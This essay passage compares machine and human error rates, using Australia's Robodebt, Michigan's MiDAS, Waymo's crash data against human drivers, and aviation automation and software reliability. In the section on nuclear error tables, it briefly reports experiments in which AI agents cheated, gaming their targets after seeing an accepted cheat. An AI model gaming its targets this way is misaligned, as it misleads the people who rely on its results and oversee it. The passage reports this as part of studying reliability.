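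It is also hard to say how much more independent people's errors are than models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. The measure also exaggerates agreement among cautious forecasters, because two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

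### Robodebt

Governments have already replaced benefits officers with software, with results much like the bad year in the first example. The two best-known systems, in Australia and Michigan, used fairly simple rules rather than language models.

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the earnings people reported with their tax records. When the two disagreed, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2016, under the scheme later known as Robodebt, software took over most of this work. It divided a person's annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average. People sometimes needed payslips that were years old to explain a discrepancy, and those who could not explain it could receive a debt based on the average.

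The rule fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the software assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. It then wrongly records that she hid her earnings and owes money.

By law, her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Every debt based only on averaging was legally wrong, but that does not establish how many people owed nothing. Early in the scheme, the government said that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to have no debt, but that figure counts only people who managed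 to explain themselves. The government later refunded the debts without recalculating each one, so the refunds do not show how many people owed nothing either.

The Department of Human Services proposed reducing the role of its officers, and the Cabinet approved the plan in the 2015 budget. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the proposal had left out a crucial problem: government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. A tribunal ruled against such debts in individual cases, but the department neither appealed nor changed the rule for everyone else. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, more than three years after the full launch.

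### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to handle unemployment claims and look for fraud. The software searched for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, much as Robodebt did over a year. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply in time, the software could issue a finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the disputed benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount.

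The agency had let MiDAS decide cases without staff review. It ended this practice in 2015, after about two years, and finished reviewing the old cases in 2017. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. A person had been involved in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. In October 2022, nine years after the launch, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

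The two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 85% and 44% to human review. Someone wrongly found to have committed fraud may also still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate, and it suggests that staff provide little independent checking when they start from a case the software has already flagged as fraud.

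Ordinary benefits work seems to have a much lower error rate. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which checks samples of its claims each year, estimated that officials' errors led it to overpay about 0.3% of its benefit spending in 2023–24 and underpay about 0.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Michigan's 85%, because they measure money rather than decisions and cover routine payments, while MiDAS judged cases it had already flagged as suspicious. British officials also use computers to calculate many payments. A fair test would give officials and software the same suspicious cases and have auditors check both.

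The Robodebt software did what its designers intended, and the mistake was in their plan. Officials who followed the same averaging rule by hand would have produced the same false debts, but far more slowly, and some might have refused or complained. Staff did raise concerns, but by then the scheme no longer depended on their agreement to each debt.

### When inconsistency is worse

Independent officials avoid repeating one error across many cases partly because they are inconsistent, which is unfair in a different way. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 American federal judges the same case files and asked what sentences they would impose. For one extortionist, the proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

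Asylum decisions can vary just as much. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so at least one of these judges must have decided many cases wrongly.

If one model replaced all the judges, an applicant's outcome would no longer depend on which judge heard the case. But if the model were as strict as the harshest judge, nearly every applicant would lose. With many judges, one judge's severity affects only the applicants assigned to that judge. This protects the system from disaster, but it doesn't help those applicants.

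A shared fault is also easier to find and repair. If a program gets every decision wrong, an auditor who checks one case properly will discover the problem. But if 1% of decisions are wrong for unrelated reasons, a sample of 100 has about a one-in-three chance of containing no errors, and correcting one error does not fix the others. An agency that corrects a faulty rule can also search its records for the people the rule harmed. Australia used its records to refund hundreds of thousands of people, whereas there is no comparable way to find every defendant whom a judge sentenced too harshly.

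But an organization can only take advantage of this if it wants to know about the fault. Australia's government did not stop averaging until almost five years after its lawyers had warned about it.

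## How to compare error rates fairly: the case of driving

Machine and human error rates are much easier to compare in driving than in benefits work. Police forces have recorded human crashes for decades, and at least one company publishes how far its driverless cars travel.

A fair comparison of error rates has six requirements:

- The machine and the people do the same task, such as driving a car with nobody else ready to take over.
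- They do it in the same conditions, since a mile of city street is not a mile of freeway.
- Both rates use the same unit of exposure, such as a mile or a trip.
- A failure of a given size is equally likely to enter the records on either side.
- Serious failures get their own count, so that a thousand scraped bumpers can't hide a death.
- The comparison states its comparator, meaning which humans it measures the machine against.

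Crash rates are easy to compare in the wrong unit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives an example on its safety page. Two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company counts the crashes its own cars are in, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. A fleet that drove exactly like everyone else would look twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with the first. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

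### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The IIHS is a research group funded by American car insurers.

The researchers began with the crash reports that the federal government has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. They merged duplicates among the 1,692 records up to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, two with no usable description, and some that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. After these exclusions, 736 incidents remained.

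These reports were still not comparable with police records. Throughout this period companies had to report even very minor incidents, while more than half of crashes by human drivers, and about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police. So the researchers read the company's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted incidents in which an airbag deployed, but usually not those in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

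They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 incidents, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. The other companies do not publish enough mileage data, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

The human figures came from police records for the same urban areas. The researchers left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

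Waymo: 64 crashes / 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Humans: 901,525 crashes / 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

(A "crash" here means one vehicle's involvement in a crash, on both sides.)

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. Some of that gap could be luck. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation of a count is about its square root, which is 8 here, so the same cars could easily have had 48 to 80 crashes over those miles, or 0.96 to 1.60 per million. The human count is so large that chance barely affects the human rate. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate at 32% of the human one, with a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 40%, so luck is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

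The cities differ a good deal:

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

We can learn almost nothing from Austin, where Waymo had two crashes and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. San Francisco has enough crashes for a useful comparison, and the advantage there is only about half as large. With 25 crashes, Waymo's true crash rate in San Francisco could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 56% lower than the human rate.

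The overall human rate also gives San Francisco too little weight, since the city's urban area has 12% of the human miles but 32% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the weighting hardly matters in this case.

### How much the coding could change

Teoh and colleagues say that the main weakness of their study is the subjective judgment about which incidents a person would have reported. The result depends heavily on that judgment. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved Waymo cars without a driver. Counting all 372 would give Waymo about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers marked as a definite "yes" would give 0.5, 88% less than the human rate. The first calculation is unfair because it compares every Waymo incident, however minor, with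 only the human crashes reported to police, but a journalist with the raw data could easily make it.

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. Its count would reach that number only if 139 of the 308 incidents the researchers left out should have been included. As a check, they looked for any mention of police involvement in the federal reports, and found it for 68% of the incidents they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". Adding back 16% of the 308 excluded incidents would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

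*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to recode the same federal reports and classified 26.8% of the incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the 21.6% that the IIHS researchers found. If the extra cases were spread evenly, Waymo's rate would be about 1.6, or 61% below the human rate.

The companies write the descriptions themselves, and this problem is harder to correct. Jang compared the model's answers with separate data on where each vehicle was damaged. According to those data, the automated car had struck something in 26 crashes, but the model's answer matched in only seven. The model tended to follow the company's account even though Jang had instructed it to go by the points of contact. Human readers might do this too. Descriptions also leave things out, and Jang found that 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment looked unreportable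 because the description never mentioned the airbag. The IIHS study avoided that error by taking airbag deployments from a separate field in the data.

Driving conditions did not match perfectly either. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. This suggests Waymo's cars spent much more of their time on slow streets, though nobody has the mileage by speed limit to confirm it. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo did not operate. Waymo's cars may have done a larger share of their driving at night than humans did, since 41% of their crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes.

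The crashes also differ in kind. In collisions between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car 91% less often per mile than people did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, although that difference was just within the range that chance could produce. The second figure bears on a long-standing suspicion that automated cars brake abruptly and get hit from behind. Jang compared only the share of crashes that took each form, across every company's driverless cars, and found that single-vehicle crashes and turns across another car's path made up a much smaller share than among human drivers.

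For some kinds of crash, there is too little data to compare the rates. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

### The company's own figures

In September 2026, Waymo published a larger analysis covering 271 million driverless miles through the end of June in five cities, including Atlanta for the first time. It reported 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reported 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, about three compared with an expected 58. The calculations are Waymo's own, but anyone can download the data behind them.

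*Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an outside review from Understanding AI, supports the general picture. It examined 45 of the most serious crashes from February to August 2025 one by one. But fault is a poor basis for comparing rates, because nobody has examined 900,000 human crashes in the same way. Both Waymo and IIHS count every crash, whoever caused it.

For San Francisco, Waymo's analysis uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS analysis uses about 1.3. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that police never learn of 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to include them, which would take the IIHS figure from 1.3 to about 1.9. The rest probably comes mostly from geography. Waymo uses human crashes from the area it serves and gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense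 and dangerous, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach comes closer to comparing its cars and human drivers under "the same conditions", but it gives the company more choices to make. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the human rate by its own method and about 76% lower by the IIHS method.

Injury counts are also biased because an empty car has nobody in it to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with no one inside. In Jang's sample of driverless crashes, someone was injured in 28% of all crashes and in 44% of those where the automated car had an occupant. The figure for human drivers' crashes was 66%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also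 82% rarer. This is a good answer, because counting airbag deployments avoids the bias from empty cars.

The comparison also depends on whether crashes are counted per mile driven or per passenger mile, because robotaxis drive some miles empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in the state are without a passenger. If that were true everywhere, each mile of passenger travel would take almost two miles of driving, and the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% per mile driven to about 64% per passenger mile. Human taxi drivers also drive some miles empty, so they would be the fairest comparison, but there are no good public data on their crashes.

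### What a record without deaths can show

Deaths are the failures people care about most, and they are rare enough to defeat this method for a long time. Suppose a car has a chance p of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

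p ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An AI agent that has made 1,000 payments without a disaster might therefore still cause one every 333 payments. Regulators' target for airliners is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that this way would take three billion flight hours without one.

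In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to cars. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated fleet would need about 275 million miles without a single death to show that it was no worse:

3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to show that its death rate was below the human one. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before selling them.

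*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that estimates of billions of miles relied on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposed a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the normal distribution.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes the more basic objection that engineers have already tested a car's parts and simulated its behavior before it goes on the road. The miles it then drives should add to their existing confidence and need not establish safety from nothing. The message also concedes that the usual calculations assume the car and its surroundings stay the same, which is normally false. Strictly speaking, a company that rewrites its driving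 software has to start counting miles again.

Mileage has become much less of an obstacle. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than the average American driver. By September 2026 it was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, and its total mileage by the end of June was close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock had said were needed.

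But the evidence on deaths is still limited. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, and Waymo in none. At the human rate, Waymo would be expected to have had 1.1 fatal crashes over its 50 million miles, and the chance of having none would be about one in three.

Over 271 million miles, the human rate would give about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its total for crashes with a serious injury or a death is about three, so at most about three were fatal. The 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 3/n with no fatal crashes, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two, where n is the number of miles driven. The bound would therefore be below the human rate of about 6/n with none or one, but not with two or three.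 The figures lean in Waymo's favor but aren't yet conclusive.

Some of these deaths will have little to do with how the automated car drove. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A fair count still includes such deaths, because the human total includes them. But when the total is two or three, one freak accident can change the conclusion.

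### Error tables in nuclear plants

Decades ago, nuclear engineers also had too few meltdowns to measure how often operators cause them. They instead broke the operators' work into small tasks, estimated the chance of error in each, and combined the results. Xiao and colleagues survey this method, called human reliability assessment.

One widely used version is *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It starts with a basic error probability of 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies this by factors for the conditions, such as 2 for high stress and 5 for poorly written procedures. An operator diagnosing a fault under high stress with poor instructions gets

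0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1,

or one error in ten attempts.

These methods also account for people influencing one another. In Swain and Guttmann's (1983) handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, if two operators each normally err one time in 100 but depend heavily on each other, the second errs about half the time when the first has erred. The chance that both err is then about 1 in 200, rather than the 1 in 10,000 it would be if their errors were independent.

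The numbers are rough but useful. Control-room tasks are narrow, operators receive similar training, and a plant's equipment changes slowly, so an estimate made for one crew is some evidence about the next.

No such table exists for general AI agents, and it would be difficult to write one. An agent's job might be "fix the login problem", which doesn't break down into a known list of steps. The table would also need different conditions, since stress and tiredness can be left out but a few words in a file may matter enormously. In Vaid's experiments, seeing an accepted cheat in place of honest work made agents more than 20 times as likely to cheat. That factor is much larger than those for stress or poor instructions, and nobody would have known to include it beforehand. One model in the same experiments never cheated, so a figure for one model can't be applied to another. Companies would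 also have replaced today's models by the time someone had measured all this.

Human reliability methods also leave out sabotage, on the reasonable assumption that plants screen their operators. An analyst can't leave it out for an AI agent that may be gaming its targets.

A table for a narrow job is more realistic. A company that uses one fixed version of a model to read invoices can check its results on 1,000 of them by hand, then have its clerks read the same 1,000 and compare the error rates. The comparison works for Waymo for roughly the same reason, since its cars do one well-defined job in a few mapped cities.

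### Which human to compare with

The drivers in the IIHS figures include people who were drunk, texting or racing. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that Waymo's cars are, on a limited scale, safer than people, who sometimes drive while impaired, tired or distracted. Comparing the cars with all these drivers is the right way to estimate how the number of crashes changes when Waymo's cars replace typical traffic. But it sets a low standard for a professional driver, because a taxi firm could not stay in business if it hired drivers at random from the road, including drunk ones.

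The average crash rate is also higher than most drivers' own rates. If ten drivers each cover a million miles, and nine have one crash while the tenth has 11, the average is two. A machine with 1.4 crashes per million miles would be 30% below that average. If all ten switched to it, total crashes would fall from 20 to 14, but the nine safer drivers would be in more crashes than before.

Britain has chosen a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and at making the roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. Many people drive less safely than this, but British law already holds them to roughly the same standard, since driving counts as careless if it falls below what a competent and careful driver would do.

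Nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash. Police record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but there is no good record of how many miles people drive drunk without crashing, or how many they drive sober and attentive. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers had covered 1% of the miles (a guess for illustration), the death rate without them would be about 60% of the average. To show that it matched that lower rate, an automated fleet would need some 460 million miles without a death, rather than the 275 million needed for the average rate. This calculation is still too simple, because alcohol can be present in a crash without causing it.

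For ordinary crashes, the IIHS figures at least allow a comparison with careful drivers, who would have to crash 68% less often than average to match Waymo. If they crash half as often as average, their rate is about 2.0 per million miles, and Waymo's is still 37% lower. Waymo has also compared its software in simulations with an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the danger, but it admits that it can't work out a crash rate from this comparison, because real people are not always in that state.

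Another candidate for comparison is a person aided by tools. New cars can brake by themselves or warn a driver who is drifting out of the lane, so the realistic alternative to a robotaxi in a few years may be a person in a much safer car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, which includes this comparison. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures imply that drivers of the newest cars had about 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general, so the tools evidently help, but they close only a small part of the gap with Waymo.

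Comparing AI with an aided person matters more in other kinds of work than in driving. A doctor with a good AI system, or a benefits officer with software that flags odd payments, may do much better than the person or the software alone. If so, the machine should be compared with the aided person, since nobody has to choose the unaided one. How much the tool helps depends on how people behave with it. IIHS warns that drivers of partly automated cars can become inattentive and trust the technology too much.

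### Whether machines should have to be safer

The public seems to want machines to be much safer than people. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, describing the vehicles as self-driving to some and as human-driven to others. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerated equally. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

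In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found across three studies with 4,566 people that participants were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high standards. They traced this reluctance to two biases, both of which proved hard to change. One is a general distrust of algorithms. The other is that most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is only somewhat safer than average seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

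People are partly right to think they drive better than average, as the example of the ten drivers shows. If a few terrible drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people really are better than average and are right to want a machine that is too, though they overestimate how much better they are.

Blame follows a similar pattern. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2025) described to participants accidents that were entirely another driver's fault. Participants held the maker of the car that was not at fault more liable when that car was automated, apparently because they found it easier to imagine what an automated car could have done to avoid the crash. A jury might well reason the same way about the death in Dallas.

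People may not act on what they tell researchers. Customers took more than 1.5 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, so the demand for a hundredfold improvement doesn't seem to be stopping many people from riding. But these customers are not a random sample of the public, and nobody asked the people who have to share the road with the cars.

On the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars are about three times as safe, which would fall a little short of the four-to-five-times standard. On Waymo's own injury figures, they are between five and six times as safe, which would meet it.

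There are some good reasons to require driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, rather than equally safe. A single fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day (a common-cause failure), and an average over past miles won't reveal that risk. The error rate is also measured for particular software in particular cities, so a margin gives some protection if the next version or the next city turns out worse. And pedestrians haven't agreed to share the road with these cars. They haven't agreed to share it with drunk drivers either, but the law tries to keep drunk drivers off the road.

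A demanding standard also gives a company a reason to reduce its error rate, which it can do more readily than the driving public can. Telling 200 million people to be more careful achieves little, but one company may be able to fix how its cars turn left within a month.

However, too strict a standard can also lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year and machines in their place would cause 700. If a government waits until the machines would cause only 200, then 300 more people die each year it waits. Waymo cites modeling by the RAND Corporation, which published Kalra and Paddock's report. In that modeling, allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound as long as the machines really are safer and an early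 disaster doesn't turn the public against them for years.

Some worry that cheap robotaxis will lead to more driving and cancel the safety benefit. Waymo argues that crashes would increase only if total mileage grew by more than 80%. Its own injury rates imply a larger margin, since its cars would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every human mile they replaced to cancel the benefit.

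Requiring self-driving cars to be moderately safer than a careful driver seems easier to defend than requiring them to match the average driver or be a hundred times safer. Most of the reasons for this margin come from uncertainty, so it should shrink as the evidence improves. The evidence is weakest for deaths, so there is a case for expanding deployment slowly and stopping quickly if the data on deaths worsen.

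These comparisons work only if outsiders can calculate the crash rate. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS data that a person might have reported to the police, but without comparable mileage data the researchers could not say whether that was many or few. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its miles by month and place. They also warn that reading crash reports one at a time, as they did for 736 incidents, will soon be impossible as the fleets grow.

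## Automation failures in aviation

Aviation has long had the kind of records that Teoh and colleagues want for driverless cars. Airlines count their flights as well as their crashes, so anyone can calculate how often a type of aircraft crashes. Airliners have had powerful automation since the 1980s, and investigators have published detailed accounts of its worst failures.

In 2025 the world's airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million, according to their trade association (IATA, 2026). Many were mishaps such as a tail scraping the runway, and eight were fatal. Over the five years to 2025, airlines averaged one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

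Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers only jets with more than 40 seats, which had three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights in 2025. It sorts them into four generations by how much their computers do:

| Generation | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 1952) | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | early 1980s |
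| 2 (from 1964) | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | late 2000s |
| 3 (from 1980) | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 (from 1988) | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, and can block a dangerous command.

The 0.04 rate excludes the deadliest recent crash of a generation 4 jet, in which an Air India Boeing 787 came down shortly after takeoff in June 2025, killing 260 people. Investigators had not determined the cause when Airbus published its figures. Including the crash would add less than 0.01 to the rate. Airbus also excludes sabotage, terrorism, military attacks and suicide, so its figures measure error and mechanical failure.

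### How much credit automation deserves

The first two rows of the table come from earlier decades, when airports, engines and training were worse. Generations 3 and 4 are easier to compare because their rates cover the same ten years. In that period, the newer jets had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight.

Some of that gap may come from which airlines fly the older jets, and where. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 3.09. The ratio between those rates is larger than the ratio between the rates for the two generations of jet, although the two groups of airlines also fly different mixes of aircraft. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison between generations, since its planes made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

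The kinds of accident that became rarer are better evidence. Fly-by-wire computers can keep a pilot from stalling the aircraft, which happens when the wing meets the air at so steep an angle that it loses lift. If this protection works, accidents in which pilots lose control should have fallen more than others. Airbus' *Accident Rates* gives a fatal loss-of-control rate 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3, while the rate of fatal accidents in which the plane ran off the runway fell by 60%. Better airlines alone would not obviously produce that difference.

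Automation therefore deserves a good deal of credit, though Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. But all these flights had pilots, so 0.04 is the failure rate of people and computers working together. We can't tell from it how often planes would crash if computers flew them alone. Waymo's figures, by contrast, come from cars with nobody at the wheel.

### One chance in a billion

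Regulators set a separate target for the aircraft's systems. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the plane. Any such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that regulators do not expect it to happen during the working lives of all aircraft of that type combined. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The European regulator, EASA, uses the same phrase in *CS-25 Amendment 24*. Both regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

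The number comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators reckoned that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do no worse, which allowed its systems one catastrophe in ten million hours. Checking every possible hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 ways for the systems to cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

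1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to one kind of failure, not to crashes in general. The FAA stresses that its numbers are not accident-rate goals. The average jet flight now lasts about 2.4 hours, so the generation 4 accident rate is roughly 17 fatal accidents per billion hours from all causes. That is well below the 100 per billion that the Concorde calculation allowed for faulty systems alone.

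To argue that they meet the target, manufacturers break each catastrophe into the smaller failures that would have to coincide to cause it. Suppose a computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets the target. But if one in 100 of the first computer's failures has a cause that also disables the backup (a common-cause failure), both will fail about once in ten million hours, a hundred times too often. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for such causes and won't accept the calculation alone if experience shows that the failure can happen.

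This works fairly well for parts that wear out, because engineers can measure how often they do. Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain faults from the start that cause failures only when a particular input triggers them. The obvious way to measure its failure rate is therefore to run it for a very long time. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Under the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the FAA's target requires three billion hours without a catastrophe. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the jets in its records have flown just under two billion hours since 1959.

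Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. They projected this trend for a program from an earlier experiment. The program would have reached the required reliability after its testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would have taken about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to let separately written versions vote, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs, two will fail together only about once in 100 million hours, provided their failures are independent. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, two could fail together as often as once in 100 hours. Testers can't rule out this tendency in very reliable programs, because two versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably show no shared failure in a century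 of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is "relatively modest".

Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA instead accepts evidence from a process called development assurance. The manufacturer lists everything the software must do, checks that the list is complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets it. The process is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. It shows how carefully people built the software but does not measure how often the software will fail.

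Butler and Finelli predicted that disasters would become more frequent unless methods changed a great deal, but for airliners they were wrong. Boeing's figures show a fatal accident rate 60% lower in the past decade than in the one before, even as aircraft came to rely more on software. Their mathematics still holds, though, and nobody could have known from testing alone that the software would do so well.

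### The 80% figure

People often defend automation by saying that human error causes 70% to 80% of air accidents. A popular version, from a 2007 article in Boeing's magazine *Aero*, is that machines caused about 80% of accidents in the early days of flight and people 20%, and that the proportions have since reversed. "People" included mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as pilots. In 2000, the psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who devised a widely used scheme for classifying accidents, attributed 70% to 80% of accidents "at least in part" to human error. An accident in which the crew mishandled an engine failure would therefore count as human error, even though the crew would have landed safely if the engine had kept running.

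The figure also depends on the period and on who compiles it. Boeing's annual summaries used to list a primary cause for each accident. They attributed about 70% of jet losses in earlier decades to the flight crew, but 55% of those in 1996–2005. Boeing no longer publishes that table and now groups fatal accidents by what happened, such as a collision or a fire.

The figure, like the claim that drivers cause 94% of crashes, is a share rather than a rate. Better engines would raise it even if pilots didn't change, and it can rise even while people improve. Suppose that aircraft once had ten accidents per million flights, eight caused by machines and two by people. If machines now cause 0.2 and people 0.8, the human share has risen from 20% to 80%, but human error causes 60% fewer accidents per flight than before.

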